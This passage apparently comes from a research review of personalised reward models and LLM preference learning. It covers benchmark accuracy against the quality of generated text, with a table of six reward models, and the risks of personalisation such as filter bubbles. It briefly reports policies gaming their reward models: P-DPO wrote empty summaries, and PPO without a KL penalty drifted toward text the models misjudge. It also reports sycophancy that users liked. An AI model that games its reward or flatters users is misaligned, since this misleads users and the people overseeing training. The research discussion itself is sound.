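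Giving the general reward models a user's past questions lowered their scores. The scores recovered, and often exceeded the original ones, when a separate model first converted the history into a predicted rubric. VPL scored between 58% and 67% without the history and between 63% and 71% with it, while PAL rose from about 50% to between 52% and 57%. The benchmark doesn't test VPL or PAL as designed. It has one question per person and no earlier comparisons to learn from, so Ma and colleagues had to replace the few-answer step with a written profile.

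### Reward accuracy and generated text

A reward model with 76% accuracy ranks 76% of ready-made pairs correctly, which is not the same as 76% of users liking the text it helps to produce. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the general point that a reward model matters only through the policy it leads to. Training searches for the text that scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the test pairs. For example, P-DPO wrote empty summaries despite its high accuracy.

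Ma and colleagues checked the link directly with six reward models. They used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and, separately, to train that model with PPO. A larger model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the users' rubrics. Without a reward model, the small model's answers averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy, mean of three domains | Best of 16 | PPO |
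|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best text, but the least accurate one was a close second. Two reward models with accuracies around 66% made the PPO-trained model worse than it was before training. The rank correlation between accuracy and text quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With only six models, even 0.37 could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will affect a policy. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so nothing discouraged the policy from drifting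 towards text that the reward models score wrongly.

### Whether to personalise at all

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. A person in the minority on tone, detail and formality gets the majority's preference on all three. Annotators are also mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, while users live all over the world. Gârbacea cites gains from personalisation of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark whose tasks include predicting a user's ratings and writing headlines in an author's style.

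Those tasks reward knowledge of a person's history, so they don't measure how much more people like a personalised assistant. The PRISM-X study comes closer, and its participants favoured the personalised model over the pooled one only 53% of the time. This supports the objection that shared models are good enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried anything better and that averages hide badly served minorities. PRISM-X participants tried both models, so the first reply doesn't apply to them, but an average of 53% could still conceal large gains for a few people.

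The main worry about personalisation is that it will narrow what people see and reinforce what they already think. A recommender system selects articles, but a language model also summarises and interprets them, so it can slant each step towards a user's existing views. If everyone relies on a differently adjusted model, people may lose the shared facts that public debate needs. A model that satisfies current preferences perfectly may also remove the challenges that lead people to change their minds. Gârbacea sets out these risks in detail, and Dong and colleagues also warn of filter bubbles and polarisation.

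Neither paper measures such effects in a personalised language model, so the concern rests mainly on reasoning and on experience with other media. PRISM-X gives the concern indirect support, because its participants liked sycophancy. But the pooled model was sycophantic too, so the problem isn't specific to personalisation.

Gârbacea replies that shared models also narrow opinion, by pushing everyone in the same direction. The evidence is a 2026 experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This is a drawback of shared models, but it doesn't show that personalised models would expose people to a wider range of views.

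The proposed compromise is bounded personalisation, in which tone, length and level of detail may vary freely but facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone. Sensitive and value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Reward factorisation could help with these safeguards, since a short list of weights is easier to inspect than an embedding. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the base rewards, and several labels, such as "informal vs. formal", closely matched the preferences the researchers had built into the data.

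Enforcing the bounds is harder. Dong and colleagues found that training on ordinary preferences reduced safety, even though no user asked for unsafe answers. If every user's reward included the same safety term, a strong enough personal preference could still outweigh it, so a minimum standard, like the thresholds discussed earlier, would be closer to what Gârbacea wants.

The boundary between style and substance is also unclear. One of Gârbacea's examples contrasts a user who prefers answers that express uncertainty with one who prefers confident answers. A model that leaves out uncertainty to suit the second user changes what that person believes as well as the tone of the answer.
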